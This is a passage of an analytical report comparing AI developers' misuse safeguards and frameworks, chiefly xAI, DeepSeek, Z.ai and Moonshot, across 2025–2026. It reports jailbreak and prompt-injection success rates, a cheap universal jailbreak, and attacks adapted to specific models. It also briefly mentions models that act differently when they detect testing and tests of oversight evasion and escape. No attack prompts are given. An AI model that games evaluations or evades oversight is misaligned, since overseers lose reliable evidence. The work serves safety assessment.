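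xAI also acknowledges that its tests are imperfect, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This is a fair response to calls for better benchmarks, but it also supports Stein-Perlman's view that a good score on MASK proves little.

xAI also makes a weaker argument, that watching Grok answer questions in public on X, Musk's social network, helps it find risks quickly. This probably works for public embarrassments such as offensive posts. But someone planning a biological attack would use a private chat, and xAI notes elsewhere in the framework that most AI use is private, so reports from other people are of limited help.

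xAI makes exceptions for information that anyone can find with an internet search and for vetted users. It also argues that a model with dangerous hacking skills might be worth giving to trusted defenders. Those exceptions are reasonable, but xAI alone decides what is easy to find and whom to trust.

### Which objections did the later versions meet?

The December version met few of them. xAI copied most of the August text and carelessly left a page number and footnote in the middle of a sentence about laboratory protocols. It kept both numerical limits, including the one for MASK. It added a definition of catastrophic risk from California law, named some security practices, such as encrypting the weights, and made risk owners responsible for audits and incident monitoring. It also promised to review catastrophic risks before using a model widely inside the company.

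The June revision changed much more, partly to follow a European code of practice. In it, xAI (2026) treats hacking as a core danger and accepts that leading models can already meaningfully help attackers. For hacking, xAI no longer relies on refusals alone, and adds filters, monitoring of live use and tests against public and private jailbreaks. It also considers attacks by human experts when judging a model. This partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint about fixed lists of questions, although xAI doesn't promise that the experts will come from outside the company.

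xAI's written security commitments also improved. The company now names the standard it follows and refers to SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an auditor checks over several months whether a company's controls work. It also promises to define which kinds of thieves it is defending against, including insiders and state-backed groups. These changes give critics more to examine than the bare assertion of 2025, though they don't prove that Grok's weights are safe.

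The wording on releases is the biggest improvement. xAI "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it finds the risks acceptable, and it has dropped the exception for models whose benefits outweigh their risks. Much of the rest is still optional. xAI "may" suspend the accounts of attackers who are actively using Grok, and it "may" shut down a running system that is making a disaster more likely. xAI has also removed the list of five steps, the names of the tests it uses and the section on outside review.

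The promise also depends on what "acceptable" means, which xAI no longer defines with a number. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins without publishing them. Dropping the MASK limit did little harm, and there is a reasonable case for judging a model on all the evidence instead of one score. But the 1-in-20 limit was useful, and xAI could have improved it by specifying that it applied under attack. Without it, xAI could release almost any model and truthfully report that it had found the risk acceptable.

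### Does xAI follow the framework in practice?

Grok 4.5 was the first major release under the June version. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its launch on 8 July, and Park noted that it came without a model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is dated 14 July, six days later, which is a much shorter wait than for Grok 4's card. The framework makes safety evaluations a condition of public release but sets no deadline for the card, and customers were using Grok 4.5 for most of a week before they could read the results.

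The fullest recent evidence is SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August. The table compares that card's refusal figures with those for Grok 4 and those in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

| | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | About 0% | About 0% | 0.93% |
| Harmful requests answered after a standard jailbreak | Up to 1% | Up to 2% | 0.04% |
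| Harmful agent tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% | Not reported |
| Dangerous biology requests refused | No separate figure | Almost all direct requests, by the filter | 100% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | No separate figure | Almost all direct requests, by the filter | 100% |

xAI changed its tests over the year, so small differences between the columns mean little. The questions for Grok 4.6 include some with well-hidden intent, for instance, which may be why it answered slightly more of them. Its perfect scores on biology and chemistry compare with 97.9% and 96.7% for Grok 4.5.

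The agent figures are more troubling. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, the share of harmful tasks the model accepted roughly doubled, and the success rate of attacks that hijack the model with hidden instructions rose from 2% to 33%. The card for Grok 4.6 reports neither test. It does report that attacks spread over many messages succeeded 1% of the time. It also includes StrongREJECT, a well-known set of jailbreak questions, on which Grok 4.6 complied with 3.9% of requests, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5.

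xAI's practice on hacking has changed along with its written framework. xAI measured Grok 4.6's hacking abilities without safeguards and gave an unrestricted version to outside evaluators, whom it doesn't name. In a separate test of refusals with safeguards on, the model complied with 6.9% of risky requests and refused none of the harmless ones. In August 2025, xAI had relied on refusals against hacking but published no separate figure for how well they worked.

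The filters may cover less than they used to. In 2025, xAI said they protected all its products. According to the Grok 4.6 card, they operate on "some deployment surfaces", which the card doesn't list. People can reach the model through xAI's own service, the coding tool Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office and several resellers. On any route without filters, only the model's training and the system prompt would guard against misuse. This doesn't break the framework, because xAI promises filters only "as appropriate".

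Tests by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, suggest that the 100% refusal rate overstates how reliably Grok refuses dangerous requests. LatchBio gave Grok 4.6 realistic laboratory data and tasks that an attacker might try to disguise. SpaceXAI reports that the model refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 was good at spotting disguises, such as files with the names removed, and at telling dangerous viral engineering from ordinary work. It refused dangerous requests more reliably than any other leading model tested. In another outside test a month earlier, researchers needed only $58 to develop a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every area they tried, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

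The hardest claim to check is that Grok 4.6 falls below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. The card refers readers to the framework for those thresholds, but the June version doesn't print them. The August and December versions had no limits on knowledge either. Only the draft did, as examples, and Grok 4.6 is far above them:

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4.6 without safeguards |
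|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 67.4% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 65% | 90.0% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cyber knowledge) | 50% | 90.1% |

xAI never adopted those examples and probably meant them for a model with its safeguards on, so this doesn't prove that Grok 4.6 broke a rule. But xAI's position has shifted. In 2025 it treated a virology score of 60% as a reason to install filters. A year later it reported 67.4% and concluded that the model would give only limited help to someone who already had training. The two scores may come from different selections of questions, and xAI may have good evidence for its conclusion, but it hasn't published any. The conclusion also doesn't cover people without training, whom UK AISI thought an unprotected Grok 4 might plausibly help.

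xAI released Grok 4.7 in September with what SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) calls an entirely new set of safeguards. The model scored 62.4% on LatchBio's benchmark, which combines refusing dangerous tasks with completing routine ones. Grok 4.6's two rates work out at about 62% on the same formula, so the new safeguards seem to have made little difference there, unless LatchBio had made the test harder. On an updated version of xAI's own hacking test, Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky requests. xAI also began offering its attack skills to selected security partners by invitation, a form of restricted access that every version of the framework has allowed. The 3.3% is a good figure if the test is realistic, but with no published limit for hacking, only xAI knows how high it could have been before the company delayed the launch.

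## Did the lagging developers' safeguards become harder to defeat?

The lagging developers' models got better at refusing harmful requests, but most of them remained easy to defeat. By 2026 they usually refused requests that openly stated a harmful purpose. Testers who tried to get past those refusals still often succeeded, though Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was a partial exception. The best before-and-after evidence is for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which became much safer between April and August 2026. Even then, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers attacked it.

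### Refusal and resistance

A tester measures refusal by asking a model plainly for something harmful and counting how often it declines, and measures resistance by counting how often it still declines when the tester tries to get past its safeguards.

Refusal stops people who ask on impulse or give up easily, but someone who seriously intends to make a nerve agent will probably try more than once. Resistance to repeated attempts therefore matters much more for preventing catastrophic misuse. A model can refuse direct requests and still lack that resistance, so a high refusal rate in a model card is weak evidence that the model would withstand a determined attacker.

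Many dangerous requests also look innocent. Security researchers write exploits as part of their work, and a request for one needn't reveal who is asking or why. A model could refuse every user who admits criminal intent and still write exploits for anyone else. Two testers can therefore get opposite results from the same model if one uses openly malicious requests and the other uses ordinary technical tasks.

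### The tests of 2025

DeepSeek's R1 started with very weak safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that at the end of January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on it using jailbreaks, and it blocked none of them. The same attacks worked on OpenAI's o1 26% of the time. SecurityWeek gives attack success rates of 36% to 96% for the other models tested, so R1 did worst, but at least one competitor was hardly better. The prompts came from HarmBench, a public benchmark that covers chemical weapons and cybercrime but also harassment and copyright violations. The result is therefore strong evidence that R1 was poorly protected in general, but weaker evidence about its safeguards against weapons misuse.

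That September, CAISI ran a larger evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

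A model can agree to help and then say nothing useful, so the detail of the answers matters too. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the jailbroken DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted tasks in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights rather than through the company's service, so the results do not reflect any filters on that service.

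Chinese testers found serious weaknesses as well. In July 2025, the think tank CAICT tested 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The tasks included writing code from a description and rewriting existing code. CAICT published the full results in November, and the newsletter AI Safety in China summarises them:

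- Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- Under advanced attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- When asked to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

CAICT rated two of the 15 models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Most of the results are anonymous, so the two high-risk models could have come from any of the three companies. Alibaba supplied most of the models, so the overall figures may mainly reflect its products. CAICT also reported that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output roughly tripled under attack.

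Comparable tests of Grok are scarce. The best ones from 2025 come from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. The Future of Life Institute reports the scores in *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). A perfect score is 1.

| Model | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | AIR average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
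| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Grok 4 and R1 already did well on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of short, plainly dangerous requests, but they did far worse on the two broader benchmarks. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports a similar divide, with only the Claude and GPT families consistently scoring above 80 out of 100 against 31 jailbreak methods.

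The Grok score is hard to reconcile with the near-zero rates in xAI's model card. The Stanford testers may have run the model without xAI's system prompt, and xAI's questions may have been easier to recognise as harmful.

### Stronger refusals in 2026

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused every direct request for help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but that nearly all of the paper's attacks succeeded. CAISI's 1 May report on the model covers only its capabilities and cost, so it doesn't update the 94% figure from the previous year.

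CAISI tested safeguards again in July, this time on Z.ai's newest model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It gave the model each request plainly, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak. The jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, and so often less useful to an attacker.

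GLM-5.2's result is the most encouraging for any lagging developer, and it covers resistance to jailbreaks as well as refusal. CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese models. But all 30 attacks were public jailbreaks, which a developer can prepare for, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist a new one.

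CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required developing working exploits, this time without an openly malicious purpose. The model never refused, even though it could exchange up to 300 messages on each task and so had many chances to stop. On biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. The biology result may overstate the danger, because a confident wrong answer would count against the model as much as a correct one.

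GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 probably gave a different result because most of the model's refusals there came in response to stated bad intentions, whereas SaferAI set technical tasks. Z.ai seems to have taught the model to recognise malicious requests much better than dangerous tasks.

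Opus 4.7 isn't a perfect standard to copy, though, because defenders such as Hugging Face also need help with hacking tasks. Z.ai could reasonably want its model to accept more of these tasks than Anthropic's does, although that is harder to justify for an open-weight model.

### Hacking tasks that the models rarely refused

British testers had the same experience with technical tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused, but its refusals did not persist. AISI was measuring how well the models could hack and observed their safeguards only incidentally, so it has no refusal rate to compare with CAISI's.

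The weak safeguards are more worrying because the models have become better at hacking, so a jailbreak that succeeds as often as it did in 2025 does more damage. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. They were also cheap to run. One attempt at a long simulated attack on a company network cost AISI an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 got further.

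Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month, and the British and American institutes tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

With that freedom, K3 performed fairly well. On the same simulated network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. K3 did worse at developing exploits. In 41 tasks it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models did so in about half.

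The assessment was preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. These limitations don't explain the safeguards' failure, because the safeguards only had to make the model refuse.

### DeepSeek's model before and after

Concordia AI's November 2026 assessment is the best evidence on whether a lagging developer's protections improved, because it compared the April and August versions of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes the assessment's 36 evaluations. Sixteen measured the model's capabilities, 13 its behaviour and any tendency towards dangerous uses, and seven its resistance to attack.

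The August version was much safer than the April one. But when the testers used jailbreaks adapted to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points across the risk areas. Concordia AI also ran the attacks with additional guardrails around the model, which improved its scores by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biology.

Suppose a model has a safety score of 90 for some risk when people ask plainly, and an attack lowers it to 40. Guardrails that add 30 points raise the score to 70, a big improvement but still 20 points below the original. If someone downloads the weights and runs the model without guardrails, the attack still lowers its score to 40.

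Concordia AI found that V4 Pro with the guardrails on was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. As with R1, DeepSeek could therefore offer its own customers a reasonably well-protected service while the downloaded version remained easy to misuse.

It is less clear whether V4 Pro became better at resisting attacks. Concordia AI reports in its summary that the August version is substantially safer than the April version, but doesn't say how far the April version's scores fell under the same attacks. If they fell just as far from a lower starting point, the August version would be better at both refusing harmful requests and resisting attacks. If the April version had so little protection that an attack could hardly make it worse, DeepSeek might have improved the model's refusals without making it much more resistant to attacks.

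Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that it did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one on access to potentially dangerous tools. Most of Fangcun's 34 evaluations tested whether the model would exceed its instructions or evade oversight, so they provide little evidence about people misusing it. The model also often seemed to detect that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

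Tencent also worked with Fangcun and another safety company to test its Hy4 model before release, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). If more Chinese developers do this with each new version, comparisons like the one for V4 Pro will become much more common.

### Which comparisons hold up?

CAISI used different attacks on DeepSeek in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026, and the models come from different companies, so the gap between DeepSeek's 94% and GLM-5.2's low figures doesn't show that Chinese safeguards improved greatly. The other possible comparisons have problems too.

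| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed besides the model | How useful it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro in April and August 2026 (Concordia AI) | Developer, tester and tests | Very little | Sound for overall safety, less clear for resistance |
| R1-0528 in 2025 (NIST) and GLM-5.2 in 2026 (CAISI) | Testing body, use of downloaded weights | Developer and jailbreaks | Weak |
| Zhipu's coding models in 2025 (AI Safety in China) and GLM-5.2 in 2026 (CAISI) | Developer | Tester, tasks and scoring | Very weak, since the earlier results are anonymous |
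| Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 (CAISI) and K3 in 2026 (UK AISI and CAISI) | Developer, one of the testing bodies | The earlier report covered capability and censorship, not misuse safeguards | None |

Grok isn't in the table because its outside tests are too different to compare. LatchBio's favourable result for Grok 4.6 came from realistic laboratory tasks, while HELM covers a broad range of harms. xAI probably did improve Grok's refusals on biology, but the jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that cost $58 suggests that Grok was still easy to defeat in mid-2026.

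The strength of the attack greatly affects all these numbers. The 94% came from one common jailbreak, GLM-5.2's results came from the best of 30, and Concordia AI adapted its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2's results would probably look worse if CAISI had done the same. CAISI did adapt its attacks in a separate test of whether outsiders could hijack an agent, and GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as the American ones.

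Small samples add uncertainty. If a model complies with three of 30 requests, its measured rate is 10%, but its true rate on similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Sampling error can't explain the gap between 94% and 8%, but it could easily explain a difference of a few points between two recent models.

CAISI also ran the Chinese models (GLM-5.2, V4 and Kimi K2.6) from downloaded weights without adding filters, but left the American companies' filters on. The comparison is fair for judging the risk of misuse, since these are the versions an attacker could use, but not for judging how well each company trains its models to refuse. It may also underrate the protection on Z.ai's own service.

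Even the good results for open-weight models are a best case, because CAISI attacked the models only through prompts and did not try to remove their refusal training. GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks therefore protects only against people who use the model without modifying it. That includes many potential wrongdoers, but probably not a well-organised criminal group.

### Can the testers be trusted?

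The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, which may affect which results CAISI chooses to emphasise. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and in the press release for the September 2025 tests, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

But political bias is unlikely to explain the main finding. CAICT, which belongs to a Chinese ministry, also found that most of the Chinese coding models it tested were at medium or high risk. Concordia AI's report, which DeepSeek paid for, found that safety fell sharply under attack. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests and withstood public jailbreaks fairly well. It would probably not have emphasised those results if it only wanted to discredit Chinese developers.

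Concordia AI's interests also deserve some scrutiny, because it offers consulting on AI safety and wrote the open-weight companion to the Shanghai framework with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models Concordia compared with DeepSeek's. The terms of DeepSeek's commission removed the most direct source of pressure. A tester that hopes for more work from Chinese developers might still soften its wording, though the numbers Concordia reported don't look lenient.

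CAISI could settle much of the uncertainty about DeepSeek by repeating its test. DeepSeek can't withdraw the released weights of R1-0528, so CAISI could give that model and DeepSeek's newest one the same requests, with the same jailbreaks, on the same servers. It could then attack both with methods developed since 2025 to see whether DeepSeek had fixed the general weakness or only the jailbreaks it knew about.

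## Did the gap to the leading developers narrow?

The gap narrowed in written frameworks and published tests. It also narrowed in pledges, but mostly because the leading developers weakened theirs. The gap in deployed protection is harder to judge, because the leaders added strong safeguards in 2025 while the lagging developers were still starting to add theirs.

Two organisations score both leading and lagging developers over time. Concordia AI's tests of models suggest that some Chinese developers were catching up in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's grades for company conduct suggest that the gap had widened by mid-2026.

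### How Concordia AI scores risk

Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss of control. It gives each model a capability score and a safety score for each risk. For misuse, the capability score reflects how well the model performs tasks such as exploiting a software flaw or correcting a laboratory protocol, and the safety score reflects how reliably the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks.

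The risk index combines the two scores, rising as a model becomes more capable and falling as it becomes safer. A weak model that answers everything can therefore get the same index as a strong model that refuses almost everything.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, releases three models in a row. A simplified index multiplies each model's capability score by the share of safety points it failed to earn:

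| Larkspur's model | Capability | Safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 60 | 20 × 0.40 = 8 |
| Second | 20 | 80 | 20 × 0.20 = 4 |
| Third | 90 | 80 | 90 × 0.20 = 18 |

Larkspur improved the safeguards for its second model, which halved the risk. It kept those safeguards for the third model, but the risk rose to four and a half times the previous level because the model could do much more. To keep the risk at 4, Larkspur would have needed a safety score of nearly 96.

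### Better safeguards and higher risk

In Concordia AI's first quarterly results, for the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had steadily low indices for all four risks. The indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models had spiked earlier and then declined for cyber, biological and chemical risks. These developers were not making their models less capable, so the most likely explanation is that their safeguards improved. None of the three had published a risk framework at the time.

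But a decline from a spike may only return a developer to its earlier level. CAISI's tests that September also found that a common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's models almost every time. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models, and loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok.

Safeguards against biological misuse were poor across the industry. Only 15% of the models tested on one set of harmful biology questions refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20%. Meanwhile, the top score on one test of exploiting software flaws had risen from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year.

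In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it seemed to contradict this by reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Larkspur's models show how both findings can be true, since the May finding is about safeguards and the August finding is about safeguards and capability together. Capability was growing very quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models could do only apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023, but in 2025 began completing tasks that usually require ten years of experience. The Future of Life Institute calls the first half of 2026 a turning point in capability, citing Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

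Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform in July, so new tests or scoring methods may account for some of the rise. The August indices may also reflect loss-of-control risk, where safety hadn't improved.

As models become more capable, any remaining gap in safeguards becomes more dangerous. Suppose a leading developer's model has a safety score of 95 and Larkspur's has 80. If both have a capability score of 20, their risks are 1 and 4 on the simplified index. If both capability scores rise to 90, the risks are 4.5 and 18. Larkspur hasn't fallen further behind in safeguards, but the difference in risk has grown from 3 points to 13.5.

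### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than misuse. In the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

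| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

Z.ai and DeepSeek improved in winter 2025 and then lost some or all of the gain. On a scale where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1, the three leaders were on average about 1.2 points ahead of xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek that winter and more than 1.6 points ahead by summer 2026. None of the leaders' grades rose and OpenAI's fell, so the gap widened only because the other three companies' grades fell further.

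This doesn't prove that those companies' misuse safeguards got worse, because the summer edition added indicators on military use and on how companies handle serious incidents. A company can also lose marks for its whistleblowing policy or its political lobbying. The grades for risk assessment are more relevant, because they cover tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

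The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover the busiest period for the Chinese developers, which included Z.ai's delay, Moonshot's data removal and DeepSeek's policy. The grades are a good guide to the gap in the spring, but not in December.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The survey covers matters companies often keep private, such as outside testing before release, so a company that doesn't answer can miss credit for work it has done. But answering didn't obviously help Z.ai, which scored 0.88 to Alibaba's 0.87.

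Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. That may explain why no company scored above a C+, but it is less likely to explain their ranking, since the same experts graded all nine.

### What the leaders added in 2025

When Anthropic and OpenAI added stronger protections to their models in 2025, both explained how their filters worked and published evidence that the filters were fairly hard to defeat. Google DeepMind also used filters but, like xAI, disclosed very little about them.

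The leaders also had to stop criminals from stealing their models. Anthropic said it was protected against organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies. But shortly before it had to meet its own security standard, it had changed it to exclude employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. This was a significant exception, because a hacker might get in through one of those employees. OpenAI said it had sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, but did not specify which attackers it could stop.

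Despite these weaknesses, the leading developers had much stronger safeguards than in January 2025, and they later required users to register for access to their best hacking models.

### What the leaders took back in 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's risk framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. In Version 3.0, adopted in 2026, Anthropic no longer commits to pausing unilaterally. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do safety research.

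The institute's reviewers weren't persuaded. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of changing the standards they had set for themselves, and urged Anthropic to reverse the change. They also want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Critics could make much the same complaint about xAI's latest framework.

Anthropic's argument has some force for training ever more capable models, because one company's pause might achieve little if a competitor will build the dangerous model anyway. The argument is weaker for misuse of a model that the company already sells, because the company can add filters or restrict access while continuing to compete. The pledge mattered most if those measures failed, because without it the company is under more pressure to convince itself that they are good enough.

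Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute notes that the two companies haven't defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide. The release rules at DeepSeek and Moonshot also depend on what competitors do, so developers in both countries have moved towards conditional promises.

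So far, the leading developers have mainly weakened their promises about future models rather than their protections for current ones. Anthropic kept its filters after weakening its pledge. Its framework still got a B-, the best grade in that area, while xAI got a D and DeepSeek failed.

### Meta, Alibaba and Mistral

Meta falls between the two groups. It had a framework by early 2025, when METR counted twelve, and the institute credits a newer version with explaining in more detail how Meta identifies risks and models threats. Meta also pays outsiders who find certain flaws relevant to catastrophic risks. It rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index while weakening its promise to pause. Meta has reached the third level, which is publishing test results, but its D+ for risk assessment suggests that those results are limited.

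The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* judged in July 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were comparable to versions of Claude and GPT from earlier that year. Both companies were months behind the leaders in capability, which is close enough for their safeguards to matter. The gap in the institute's grades was considerably larger.

As of June 2026, Alibaba had signed the Chinese industry pledge but had not published a framework. Its most important step came in November with its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the model's cyberattack skills but kept data on defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training to reduce CBRN risks, whereas Moonshot had announced removing only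 hacking data.

Alibaba is also keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max private, so it can filter requests and close accounts. That is a major advantage over Z.ai and Moonshot, if Alibaba uses it. But safety probably wasn't the only motive. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in Alibaba's top tier with downloadable weights, so Alibaba was returning to its usual practice after one exception. Alibaba also sells access to its models, which gives it an obvious reason not to let competitors host them.

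Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that smaller versions of Qwen4-Max will follow. If Alibaba publishes their weights, an attacker could try to undo the CBRN training, but the data removal should be harder to reverse. Without a before-and-after comparison like Moonshot's, outsiders can't tell how much attack skill Qwen4-Max lost.

Mistral has made little progress. It signed the Seoul commitments, never published the framework they required, and came last in the institute's index with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. The institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down severe risks and that its models did badly on safety benchmarks.

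Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using its models can add the controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The point about scrutiny is a good one, since researchers can study downloaded weights in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. But the filters a bank installs don't stop a criminal who downloads the same model. Tse and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so customers can damage its protections by accident. Releasing open weights also doesn't prevent Mistral from testing its models for help with weapons and publishing the results.

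### Where each developer stood by December 2026

In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) sees the recent steps by Chinese companies as a break from years in which they rarely published safety results. One of her examples is Tencent's 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. The card included independent evaluations of severe risks, which she describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. Her examples are real improvements, but each company has so far done this for only one model, and the next releases will show whether they keep doing it.

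The range of methods has also converged. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of developers' practices from August 2026, identifies five: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control and testing before release. By December, at least one lagging developer had tried each of them:

- Moonshot and Alibaba removed hacking data.
- Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse most openly malicious hacking requests.
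- xAI monitored the use of its models.
- Z.ai and xAI reserved some hacking features for selected partners.
- xAI tested its models for dangerous knowledge.

But no lagging developer is known to have combined all five against both cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The table compares early 2025 (before the arrow) with December 2026 (after it) on the five levels. "Unknown" means there is too little public evidence to judge. Developers don't always reach the levels in order. Moonshot, for example, has changed how it trains a model without signing either pledge or publishing a framework.

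| Developer | Pledge | Framework | Published misuse tests | Deployed safeguards | Holds under outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Yes → weakened | Yes → revised | Yes → yes | Partial → much stronger | Partly → partly, and better than most |
| Meta | Yes → weakened | New → more detailed | Some → some | Unknown → unknown | Unknown → unknown |
| xAI | Yes → yes | Draft → final, without published limits | No → yes | Refusals → refusals and some filters | Unknown → mixed results |
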